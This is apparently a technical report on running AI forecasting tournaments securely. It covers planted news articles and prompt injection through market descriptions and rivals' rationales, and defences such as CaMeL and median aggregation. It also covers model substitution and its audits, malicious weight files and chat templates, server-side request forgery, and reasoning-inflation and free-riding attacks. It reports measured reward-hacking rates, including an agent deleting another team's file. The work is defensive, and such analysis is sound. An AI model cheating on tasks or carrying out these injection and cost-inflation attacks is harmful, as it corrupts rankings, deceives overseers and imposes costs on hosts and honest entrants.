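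A prize seeker could exploit this in the example arena. Suppose an entrant plants articles on 20 of the 400 questions and tells its own agent to distrust the invented news service they cite. If every rival moves its forecast from 0.30 to 0.70 on those questions, and 0.30 was the right probability, the rivals' average Brier scores worsen by an expected 0.16 × 20/400 = 0.008. That is an upper limit, since some agents would miss or discount the articles, but a difference of 0.008 can move an entrant several places on a close leaderboard.

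The host may not notice an attack from the average scores. On Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, the forecasters picked the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after. Their accuracy fell from 50% to 15% where the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% where it happened to be right. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, articles arguing for No improved one forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217, because most of the questions resolved No.

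### Text that arrives with the question

A planted article reaches an agent only if it appears in the search results, but every agent receives the question's description. On Manifold, one of the markets from which ForecastBench draws questions, any user can write a question description. A host that copies market text automatically will also copy any command or false background information in it.

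*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a partial defence. The arena takes questions from Polymarket and records forecasts on a blockchain. In the sample agent, the model refers to each market by its position in the list, and the program looks up Polymarket's identifier. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that this prevents prompt injection through raw identifiers. It also prevents the model from naming a market outside the list. But the identifiers are machine-generated strings of letters and digits, which were unlikely to contain hidden instructions anyway. The same agent has one tool that fetches the market's details and another that searches the web, and numbering the markets does not change the text these tools return.

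A better defence is for the host to read each description, remove links and irrelevant material, and freeze the approved text so that its author cannot change it later. Reviewing 400 descriptions at three minutes each takes 20 hours. The host should keep the resolution criteria word for word, because a paraphrase could make agents forecast a slightly different question from the one the market settles. Foresight Arena also chooses the markets with the most trading in the previous 24 hours, which makes it harder to get a newly created market into the competition.

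### Rationales that rivals publish

In its first bot tournament, Metaculus hid the required rationales from competitors until each question closed, 24 hours after it opened, then made them public. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) still requires a comment with each forecast, but its basic rules don't specify when rivals can read it.

When rationales are published matters because they are a convenient place for an attack. A rationale's author has a motive, and an agent looking for other forecasters' arguments will treat the rationale as highly relevant. It could contain a command or cite an event that never happened. Hiding rationales until a question closes protects that question completely but not later ones, since a season often returns to the same company or election and an agent researching the new question may find the old comments. The host can prevent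 this by excluding the arena's own pages from its search tool or by publishing all rationales at the end of the season.

In Foresight Arena, agents submit sealed forecasts, but they can also post their full reasoning to a store that anyone can read. If the reasoning appears before the deadline, it can mislead rivals' agents even while the forecast itself is still sealed. The sample agent limits the problem by starting its forecast no more than ten minutes before the deadline. A host can remove the problem by withholding the reasoning until the deadline has passed.

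Delaying access to rivals' rationales can make the collective forecast worse, because forecasters can learn from each other. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus let its professional forecasters see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. An arena that ranks individual agents loses little from the delay, since its forecasts are meant to be independent anyway.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

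CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, prevents commands in a web page from controlling an agent's tools. It uses two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the pages. It writes a short program, such as "run these three searches, extract the reported events from each result, and forecast from the list".
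2. A reading model receives the pages. It has no tools and can only fill in the fields the plan asks for, such as an event, a date and a source.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of which values came from untrusted pages. Before each tool call, it checks whether the host's policy allows those values to go there.

A page may contain an instruction to send the agent's notes to an outside address, but that instruction cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL trusts the user's request, which in an arena would include an entrant's prompt and perhaps a stranger's market description, so the host has to change how the plan is made. The host could write the plan itself, or let an entrant's prompt shape it and rely on the policy to limit what any plan can do.

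CaMeL cannot stop a false or malicious web page from distorting the forecast. The policy has to let information from web pages affect the probability, or the agent could not use the news at all. If the reading model accepts a false report, it will enter the bankruptcy in the right field with a date and a source, and it can enter the same thing if it follows a planted command. The interpreter allows the entry in both cases because the policy permits both the value and its destination.

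Fixing the plan in advance may lower accuracy, because a plan written before the first search cannot anticipate what the agent will find. A good researcher, for example, might read about a court case and then search for the judge's earlier rulings. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of accuracy for a forecasting agent. A fixed plan also adds less protection in an arena whose only tool is a restricted search, because a hijacked agent there can do little except search for the wrong things.

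*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) collects several related designs. The most useful one for forecasting gives each document to a separate model call and then combines the results, so that a command in one document cannot affect how the agent reads the others. Unlike CaMeL, this design can also limit the effect of false evidence if the program takes the median of the results. If seven calls each read one article and make a forecast, one planted article changes only one forecast and barely moves the median, but an attacker who plants four of the articles can control it.

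### Filtering the evidence

Both experiments on false news also tested defences, including versions of this median. The second and third columns of the table show the percentage of opposed forecasts that the attack flipped.

| Defence | Attack it stopped | Attack that got through | Effect when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 2,000 approved publishers (Lu and Zhang) | Five articles from obscure publishers: 74% → 14% | The same articles with forged publisher names: 77% | Brier score almost unchanged (0.250 → 0.248) |
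| One forecast per article, then the median (Lu and Zhang) | One article: 56% → 18% | Five articles: 52% | Brier score improved (0.250 → 0.222) |
| A model removes passages it thinks are fabricated (Zhang and Stadie) | One invented article: 74% → 23% | A real article with one fact changed: 32% | Lost 34% of genuine passages |
| Eight forecasts from separate parts of the archive, then the median (Zhang and Stadie) | One invented article: 82% → 14% | Four articles telling the story in different ways: 38% | Changed 21% of decisions, against 9% in a plain re-run |
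| Removal and separate parts together (Zhang and Stadie) | Four invented articles: 38% → 11% | Sixteen altered copies of a real article: 18% | Lost 39% of genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions |

Some forecasts flip by chance without any attack, and the reduced figures in the second column are close to that chance rate. The sixteen altered copies, however, beat the combined defence, flipping 18% of opposed forecasts, against about 9% by chance. The combined defence is the strongest against several articles, but it needs 48 model calls for each forecast. It also needs an archive that the host can divide into parts, which rules out ordinary web search.

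The drawbacks in the last column are hard to translate into tournament scores. Zhang and Stadie did not detect a fall in accuracy from either defence alone, but their results were too noisy to reveal a drop of a few points. They did find that dividing the archive cut the response to genuine fresh news by about a third. That should hurt most on questions where the latest report matters, which are also the ones where a skilled agent can hope to beat the market.

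Zhang and Stadie propose a rule that discounts any event reported by only one source. In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervising model flagged that the story came from a single report or was missing from other coverage, but it could act on that doubt only if it was highly confident in a different forecast. The rule is untested. It would have to count near-identical articles as one source, and it would make agents slow to update on a true story that only one outlet has reported.

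### Approved sources and shared evidence

Approved-source lists work better if the host enforces them outside the model. Lu and Zhang defeated their own list by changing the publisher's name in the article's record. On the live web, the host's program can check which domain served the page, which is much harder to forge. Attackers can still publish through an approved site if it carries press releases or readers' comments. Zhang and Stadie cite a false 2021 announcement, sent through the press-release service GlobeNewswire, that Walmart had partnered with the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied it. The host should therefore approve sections of sites instead of whole domains where it can.

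A list also excludes honest but obscure sources, such as a local newspaper covering a small election. The Brier score in the table is almost unchanged, which suggests that excluding them reduces accuracy little on average, at least for weak forecasters. But entrants who specialise in finding such sources would lose their advantage.

The host can go further and give every agent the same frozen packet of evidence, as Prophet Arena does with news and market prices. The host runs the searches at a fixed time, saves the text of the results, checks it, and sends it to all the agents. In Prophet Arena's published experiments, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o with web access as the only searcher. This searcher also reads untrusted pages, so a planted command could make it leave out an article the attacker wants hidden. For this reason, the host should also check the discarded results.

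Freezing the evidence makes thorough checks practical. The example arena has 120,000 runs but only 400 questions. If a filter needs 40 model calls to check the evidence for a forecast, as in Zhang and Stadie's combined defence, checking every run separately takes 4.8 million calls, while checking one packet per question takes 16,000. A person could spend ten minutes on each packet and finish in about 67 hours. They could also phone a company or look for its official filing, which a model that sees only the passage cannot do.

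The main drawback is that the arena no longer measures research skill. Restricting agents to one search provider seems to matter little by itself. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compared eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and any differences in score could have been noise. Denying agents a second search after they have read the first results may matter more. A packet also goes out of date, so the host should build it shortly before the forecasts are due.

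A false article that gets through the checks reaches all 300 agents at once. It damages the forecasts more than the ranking, because rivals make the same mistake. On the market questions, the four models that Zhang and Stadie tested reversed at similar rates, between 73% and 77%. A shared error also shifts the average of the agents' forecasts. Having each agent search separately doesn't necessarily prevent this, since many may use the same news service. For example, Metaculus (2026) helps FutureEval entrants with search costs through a partnership with AskNews.

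A shared packet also makes it easier to deal with a planted article discovered after the forecasts are in. The host knows that every agent received the article and can drop the question for everyone, under a rule announced before the season. When agents search separately, the host first has to work out from the logs which agents read the article, and dropping the question would also penalise an agent that found it and rightly distrusted it.

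## Risks that come with letting entrants choose the model

Even a host that has vetted all the evidence doesn't fully control what an agent does with it, because the entrant usually picks the model. The host may limit entrants to its own list of models, or let them choose any model on a routing service, which forwards requests to many companies' models. It may also let entrants supply their own model, either as a file of weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or as the address of a server that runs it.

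### Choosing from the host's list

A hostile entrant will look for the least protected model on the list, so one poorly protected model in a list of twenty is a risk even if the other nineteen are well protected.

Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published tests of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but not the purpose of the task. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded how often each cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell between 16.6% and 44.1%.

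A model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A host's list therefore has to name exact versions. Small differences between models mean little because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The 62.8% rate can't be used to estimate how many of the example arena's 120,000 runs would involve cheating, because Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent something to exploit. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent that can only search and return a number has nothing to delete. It also can't tell whether a shortcut has worked, because nobody can grade a forecast until the event has happened. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is what NIST, the US standards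 agency, calls solution contamination, where an agent uses information it was not meant to have during the test. A forecasting agent would do this if it found the outcome of a question that was supposed to be open.

The rates also describe models that nobody has asked to cheat, whereas an entrant can prompt a model to do so. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, strict instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. If a prompt can lower the rate that much, a hostile one can probably raise it. Monitoring won't catch all cheating either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may miss cases.

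Models also differ in how firmly they refuse harmful requests. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attempts to break models' safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each of an entrant's 400 runs were an independent attempt at these rates, about one would succeed against the most resistant model and 46 against the least. Refusals can also hurt honest entrants. Suppose a cautious model declines eight of the 400 questions, perhaps because they concern a war or a politician's death, and the host scores each refusal as a forecast of 0.5. An average score of 0.150 would then worsen to 0.152.

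Models rank differently again on resistance to planted instructions. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, although they ranked in the middle for cheating. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider it tested.

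The list of allowed models should be stricter when agents have more powerful tools. A model with a bad record of cheating poses little risk if agents have only a restricted search, but the host should exclude it if they can run code or share files, even though some entrants won't be able to use the model they wanted.

### Any model name on a routing service

OpenRouter, a large routing service, gives customers access to many companies' models through one account and one address. The customer's program names a model in each request. Several providers may run the same open-weight model, and OpenRouter chooses one unless the customer specifies which to use.

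The choice of provider can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared providers of six open models on the same tasks. Llama 3.3 70B solved between 40% and 75% of multi-step mathematics problems, depending on the provider. These tests were short, so chance explains some of the spread, but on larger benchmarks, one provider's Llama was nearly normal on factual questions and severely degraded on reasoning. Providers that charged more did not reliably give better answers.

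Providers can change how a model runs without changing its name. They may quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory), switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off, or add hidden instructions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found that providers differ in how much text they accept for the same model, so a long packet of news might fit at one provider but not at another.

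In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 versions of 13 open models that providers serve on OpenRouter. Outright substitution was rare, and 92 versions matched the listed model. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. Changed settings were more common. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 providers, on no calls at three, and on 38% of calls at the remaining one.

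Parikh also asked models for the date without giving it to them. GPT-5.5 and several older OpenAI models answered correctly, so something outside the visible prompt must have supplied the date. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models could not give the correct date. A forecaster needs the date to work out how much time is left, and the host can remove this difference between models by including the date in its own message.

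Unofficial resellers are riskier than established services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### How audits detect a substituted model

Asking a model for its name is unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different name. Audits compare behaviour instead. Parikh's method uses one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". A model that gives an unusual answer, such as "petrichor", tends to give it again. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

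Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned the idea into a statistical test:

1. The auditor puts five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number from a set, to a trusted source of the model 1,000 times each.
2. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect provider 50 times each.
3. For each question j, a chi-squared test gives pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sources behave identically.
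4. The auditor combines the five results:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)], and the combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent gives a lot of weight to a single revealing question. If four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5) and the fifth has p = 0.0001, the combined p is about 0.0005, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

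The earlier *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported much less success at detecting substitutions. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original. A statistical comparison of texts also failed when the provider used the quantized model for only a fifth of its replies. The results are compatible because Miao and colleagues mostly measured detection of a complete swap for a different model, which is easier to catch than quantization or occasional substitution.

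Audit results aren't proof either way, because a changed setting can make an honest provider fail, and a dishonest provider can pass by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model. An arena host can resend forecasting questions from earlier in the season, with a fixed prompt, and check whether the probabilities have shifted. These requests would look like ordinary traffic, though the host would probably need more of them than of one-word questions.

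### When one prompt appears to beat another

A change of provider can reverse the result of a contest between prompts. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compared two prompts for sorting 1,000 support tickets, one with worked examples and one without. The scores for Llama 3 8B at two providers were as follows (higher is better):

| Prompt | Together | DeepInfra |
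|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.378 | 0.319 |
| With examples | 0.255 | 0.409 |

Anyone who tested only at Together would have concluded that examples hurt. Part of the reason is that 15.1% of the replies to the longer prompt were unreadable there, compared with 3.3% at DeepInfra. Together served a quantized version of the model and DeepInfra a higher-precision one, but the cause could be the precision or something else about the provider. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in this check, barely changed.

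The harm depends on whether the substitution affects entrants equally. Suppose a model averages a Brier score of 0.150 at one provider and 0.180 at another, and a fifth of all runs, chosen at random, go to the worse provider. Over 400 questions, this would typically separate two equally good prompts by less than 0.001. But if only one entrant has a fifth of its runs sent there, perhaps because the host processes them at a busy hour, that entrant's average worsens by 0.006, which could drop the entrant several places in the ranking.

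The remedy is to fix, or pin, the provider, the dated version of the model, its precision and its reasoning setting. The host should also switch off automatic fallback to other providers, and run all the agents that use a given model on the same question at about the same time. Pinning makes outages more disruptive, because no other provider takes over. During the 43 days over which He and colleagues repeated their measurements, some providers left the market or began to limit requests. The host therefore needs a rule, announced in advance, for rerunning or dropping the affected questions.

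Checking that a pinned model hasn't changed is cheap. At the highest cost Miao and colleagues measured, auditing 20 models weekly over a 17-week season would come to about $16, plus $19 for the initial reference answers.

### Weights from strangers

An entrant who has trained a model may want to submit the weights for the host to run. Weights are numbers, but some file formats used to store them can also contain programs. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has traditionally saved weights with Python's pickle module. Python's documentation warns users never to open pickle files from untrusted sources, because doing so can run any code the file's author chose. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to block such code, but a 2025 security advisory, CVE-2025-32434, disclosed a way around it in versions 2.5.1 and earlier.

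Unusual models often come with their own Python code, which the loading program runs if the operator allows it. Another 2025 advisory, CVE-2025-66448, describes a flaw in vLLM, a popular inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests). A model's configuration file could make vLLM download and run code even when the operator had forbidden it.

A less obvious risk is the chat template, a small script, usually stored with the model, that combines the host's instructions, the entrant's prompt and the question into a single text input for the model. CVE-2024-34359, an advisory for the llama-cpp-python library, describes how a template inside a model file could run commands on the computer that loaded it. An entrant can also cheat without attacking the computer, by supplying a template that leaves out the host's instructions or moves them below the entrant's.

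A host can avoid most of these problems by refusing bundled code, writing the template itself, and accepting only the Safetensors format, which stores numbers and descriptive data but no programs. Refusing bundled code excludes models whose design needs it, and a model may perform worse if the host's template differs from the one used in training. The inference server can still have flaws, so the host needs to keep it updated and isolated from the scorer and other entrants' files.

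The host should also record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, because two builds with the same model name can behave differently. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two builds of Llama 3.2 1B from different sources. Even before quantization, only 63 of the 429 definitions they wrote were identical.

An entrant can train its model to ignore the host's instructions, so the usual ranking of system, developer and user messages offers no protection. The host has to treat every reply and tool request as if the entrant had typed it.

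### Addresses from strangers

Entrants who do not want to hand over their weights may ask the host to call their own server instead. Letting entrants choose the address can be dangerous if the host's machine makes the calls, but it can be safe if the entrant's machine makes them. For Prophet Arena's trading benchmark, entrants install AI Prophet's ai-prophet package on their own computers and can enter any web address that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The package sends its model calls to that address and passes only the resulting trades to Prophet Arena.

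Letting entrants choose the model's address is useful when the agent runs on their own computer. The address "localhost", which means "this machine", lets an entrant use a model running on the same computer. A wrong address harms nobody else, because the requests come from the entrant's network and carry the entrant's API key.

If a host ran the package and let entrants fill in the address, "localhost" would mean the host's machine. Other addresses could point to the question database or to an administration page that accepts requests only from inside the network. Many cloud providers also have an internal address that gives programs temporary passwords. Getting the host's machine to send requests to addresses like these is called server-side request forgery. The entrant may be able to read the internal server's response in an error message or a run log. Even when the log is private, the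 time a request takes can reveal which internal machines exist.

If the host's program attaches the host's API key to every model call, an entrant can also steal the key by supplying the address of a server that records the requests it receives.

A host that accepts addresses from entrants can reject internal ones, but it has to check again when it connects, because a domain's owner can point the domain at a different machine after the first check. The host also has to check where each redirect leads. It is simpler to have entrants' programs connect to the host, collect the questions and send back forecasts, as FutureEval's bots do. The host then never connects to an address that an entrant chose, and it can still enforce a ten-minute deadline.

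Under either arrangement, the host can't tell who or what produced the forecast. The sample code in AI Prophet's *ai-prophet-core* registers a participant under the model name "custom:my-agent", a label the entrant makes up. The forecasts could come from a different model, several models or a person. The audits described above help little, because an entrant can forward the test questions to the claimed model and answer the real ones another way.

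Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence of which model an entrant is running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which program and weights they loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced a busy server's output by about 3%. But every entrant would need suitable hardware, and the host would have to inspect the program as well as the weights, since an approved model could run alongside code that fetches a person's estimate.

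### The case for an open choice

A short list of pinned models is safer, but it also limits which ideas can compete. Small, specialised systems can beat large general ones on narrow tasks. In the study of support tickets, the best language model scored 0.477, far below conventional classifiers trained for that job. Specialised systems may also do better on forecasting questions about, say, economic statistics, but an arena that admits only well-known chatbots could not test this.

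Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. A company can withdraw a closed model at any time, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. A host that keeps the weights file can repeat the experiment years later, although the model may by then have access to the outcomes of the original questions.

As a compromise, the host can let entrants nominate models before the season, then test each one, pin its version and offer it to everyone. This takes staff time and delays new models, but it lets a little-known model compete on the same terms as a famous one. Entrants with a private model can join a separate track, where they run their own agents and the leaderboard marks the model's name as unverified.

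The model usually affects the score more than the prompt does, so an overall ranking makes it hard to see which prompts are good. To make this easier, the host can run its own standard prompt on every model and publish how much each entrant improves on that prompt's score with the same model. In the example arena this takes 8,000 extra runs, an increase of about 7%. Separate rankings for each model would also help, but with 300 entrants and 20 models the average group would have only 15 members, and unpopular models might have one or two. Entrants who pick weak models may find it easier to improve on the standard prompt, so the host should show the improvement beside the overall ranking and not use it to award the main prizes.

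## Running up the bill and using the arena as a free model

In the example arena, the host pays for all 120,000 runs, so an entrant can run up the host's bill by submitting an agent that does much more work than the question requires. An entrant who wants to hurt the host can do this without stealing a key or misleading a rival.

### What a season costs

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, and separately for tools such as web search. A season therefore costs:

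entrants × questions × updates × (input tokens × price + output tokens × price + tool calls × price)

The part in brackets is the average cost of one run. "Updates" is the number of times each agent forecasts the same question, which is 1 in the example arena. Metaculus doesn't require bots to revise their forecasts in its normal FutureEval tournaments, but bots in its Market Pulse tournament have to do so continuously.

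With one forecast per question, 300 × 400 = 120,000 runs cost $12,000 at $0.10 each and $360,000 at $3 each. Both per-run costs are realistic at late-2026 prices. The table applies the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* to a light run (20,000 input tokens, 3,000 output tokens and three searches) and a heavy run (200,000 input tokens, 30,000 output tokens and 20 searches).

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Light run | Season of light runs | Heavy run | Season of heavy runs |
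|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.03 | $4,020 | $0.24 | $28,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $12,000 | $0.90 | $108,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.31 | $37,200 | $3.00 | $360,000 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at the same token prices as Haiku, and GPT-6.1 Sol at the same prices as Sonnet. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 searches, so searches make up most of the bill with the cheapest models.

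Bot makers report similar costs. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a Metaculus entrant's account, puts the unmodified template at $0.109 per question. The entrant cut this to $0.004 by using cheaper models and fewer tokens, but expected the forecasts to get worse. The top 15 prize winners in FutureEval's Fall 2025 season spent more, about $1.40 per question. An average of $3 would be high, but entrants have no reason to economise when the host is paying.

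Input tokens add up quickly because the agent's program resends the whole conversation with every call, and the provider charges for all of it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for N calls that begin with a prompt of P tokens and add a tool result of T tokens each time:

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens. Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and reads ten pages one at a time before it answers. It makes 11 calls, each of which resends the prompt and every page read so far, so the provider charges for 22,000 + 55 × 2,500 = 159,500 input tokens, although the prompt and pages together contain only 27,000.

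Caching, a discount on text that the provider has recently processed, makes this much cheaper. With Claude Fable 5.2, cached text costs a fortieth of the normal price. Caching also helps a host that gives every agent the same packet of evidence. Sending a 20,000-token packet to 300 agents that use Fable 5.2 costs $48 per question without caching and about $1.40 with it. The packet has to come before the entrant's prompt, because caching only works on text that is identical from the beginning, and the runs have to follow one another within minutes.

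### Making one run expensive

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can prolong the reasoning by adding unrelated problems to material that a model consults. The model worked on those problems before answering the original question, usually about as accurately as before. Reasoning grew by up to 27, 46 and 12 times on three sets of questions. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues also tried three commercial and open-source detectors, and none flagged the attack.

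A hostile entrant can write the prompt directly instead of planting a page. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that provoke very long reasoning. Detectors that examined only the prompt missed 99.8% of them, so screening submissions is unlikely to help.

Providers limit the length of a single reply, which limits both attacks. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that gets around this limit by spreading the waste over many calls. A hostile tool server kept the agent calling it with long messages before returning the correct result. Each reply was capped at 16,384 tokens, but an agent that makes five calls can write up to five times as many.

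The next table converts the results into money at $40 per million output tokens.

| Study | Reported increase | Tokens written under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (largest increase, OpenAI's o1) | 46× | 7,440 | $0.30 |
| Liu and colleagues (average of ten models) | 6–7× | 18,759 | $0.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues (largest increase, Mistral Large) | 658× | 57,255 | $2.29 |

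The multiples are a poor guide to the bill because they depend on how much the model wrote before the attack. Zhou and colleagues' 658-fold increase started from 87 tokens. A forecasting agent normally writes thousands, so the same attack would multiply its costs far less. An entrant who provoked 18,759 tokens on each of the 400 questions would cost the host $300, which is annoying but not ruinous. A planted page can cost more because all 300 agents may read it. If they all did, at $0.30 per reading, one planted page for each of 20 questions would cost $1,800.

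*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to an arena, in which a customer writes an agent's prompt and the service provider pays for its model calls. The customer also supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether some background work has finished. Neither the prompt nor the tool caused trouble alone, but together they kept the agent checking after it had done its job. In one example, the number of tool calls rose from five to 200, stopping only at the experiment's limit. The largest increase in requests was almost 94-fold. Every attacked run still passed the checks on the original task, so a host can't assume that an agent with a sensible forecast behaved normally.

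An arena that doesn't let entrants add tools avoids this attack and the one by Zhou and colleagues, but it is still exposed to approved services that return hostile material. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled only what such a service returned. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one.

These experiments ran under limits, so they do not show the worst case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's maximum reply as 128,000 tokens, which costs $6.40 at $50 per million tokens. An entrant whose agent made 20 such calls on each of 400 questions would cost the host $51,200, over four times the budget for a whole season at $0.10 a run.

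Two cruder methods exploit the host's own software. An agent can deliberately return an unreadable answer so that the host's program tries again. Five retries make the run six times as expensive, and a program that retries until it receives a number may never stop. An entrant can also flood the submission page. If the host tests each new version on ten questions at $0.10 per question, a script that submits 5,000 versions overnight costs the host $5,000.

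### Free riders and the host's account

A free rider's agent does an unrelated job, such as translating a document or writing code, puts the result in the rationale field and returns 0.5 as its forecast. The forecast is valid, so a parser that checks only the number will accept it. In an arena that allows $3 a run, one entrant could get $1,200 of free model use in a season.

Freezing prompts before the questions appear makes free riding less convenient, because the entrant can't send a new job with each question. A long prompt can still contain many jobs, which is one reason to limit its length. The host should also keep agents from opening arbitrary web pages, because an entrant could post new work on one every day.

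Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a related theft outside forecasting. In their LeechHijack study, a tool inserted unauthorised work into the results of legitimate calls, and somebody else's agent carried it out. The study shows that the technique can work, but not how often it is used. No comparable case from a forecasting arena appears to be public, but free riding would be easy to miss unless the host reads what its agents write.

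If transcripts average 3,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 can read all 120,000 of them for about $36 and flag those that have nothing to do with the question. A free rider can try to deceive the model too, so the host should also look for agents that always return 0.5 or never search for anything related to the question.

Some unrelated work may also break the provider's rules, and the provider sees only the host's account. If it restricts or closes that account, all agents that use its models stop, including those of honest entrants.

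Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes part of this monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and its safeguards send many flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. The page has no information on when Anthropic would suspend an account. An honest agent forecasting an epidemic or a cyberattack could trigger these safeguards and get an answer from a weaker model than its entrant chose, so the host should record which model replied.

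To limit the damage, the host can open a separate account for the arena, so that a suspension doesn't interrupt its other work. It can also label each request with a pseudonymous code for the entrant, if the provider accepts one. The provider can then tell the host which entrant caused a problem, and the host can remove that entrant before the provider blocks everyone.

### Limits from submission to the end of the season

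The host can limit spending at each stage of a run, starting with submissions, and use a gateway to enforce the limits on model and tool calls. The example arena could accept at most three new versions a week from each entrant, test each version once on an old question, and limit prompts to 1,500 tokens. Every call includes the prompt, so long prompts are expensive. On Fable 5.2 without caching, a 50,000-token prompt alone costs $4.40 over an 11-call run.

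Before a run starts, the host should reserve the most it could cost from the entrant's budget, then return whatever is unspent when the run ends. If the host only checks the balance, an entrant with $1 left could start 20 runs costing $1 each at the same moment. All 20 would pass the check, and the entrant would spend $20.

The most a run can cost depends on the caps for tokens and tool calls. Suppose the example arena allows 75,000 input tokens, 7,500 output tokens and ten searches per run, counting every token each time the provider charges for it. On Fable 5.2, a run then costs at most $1 ($0.60 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.10 for searches), so one entrant can waste no more than $400 in a season. The output cap has to include reasoning tokens, and it has to cover the whole run, because a cap on each reply doesn't limit the number of replies.

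An agent that reads ten full web pages would exceed this input cap. The host can shorten each result to about 900 tokens, which cuts the total from 159,500 to 71,500. Deleting old results saves more tokens but removes what the agent has read from its context. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, Zhang and colleagues' agents succeeded 10 or 11 times, depending on the provider, when the results were compressed, and twice when they were deleted.

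Zhang and colleagues also tested a program that checked limits on prompt size, conversation growth, repeated calls and total spending before each new model call. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays, and in a separate live test it blocked ten attacks and let 20 harmless tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps, so the test is weak evidence of how often such limits would interrupt an agent doing long research. An attacker who knows the limits can also stay just below them.

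A time limit catches runs that hang or are very slow. When time runs out, the host's program should cancel the model call, not just stop waiting for it, or the provider may keep generating text and charging for it. Time limits matter even more if the host runs models on its own machines, because a slow run delays everyone else's. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, hostile requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64.3% of computing time, even with replies capped at about 32,000 tokens. A host that runs its own models should therefore also give each entrant a fixed share of the machines.

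If the answer is unreadable, the host should allow one retry and charge it to the same budget. Honest agents need that retry, which would cut the share of unreadable replies in the support-ticket study from 15.1% to about 2.3% if failures were independent. The host can send back the agent's last reply and ask only for the number, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the research.

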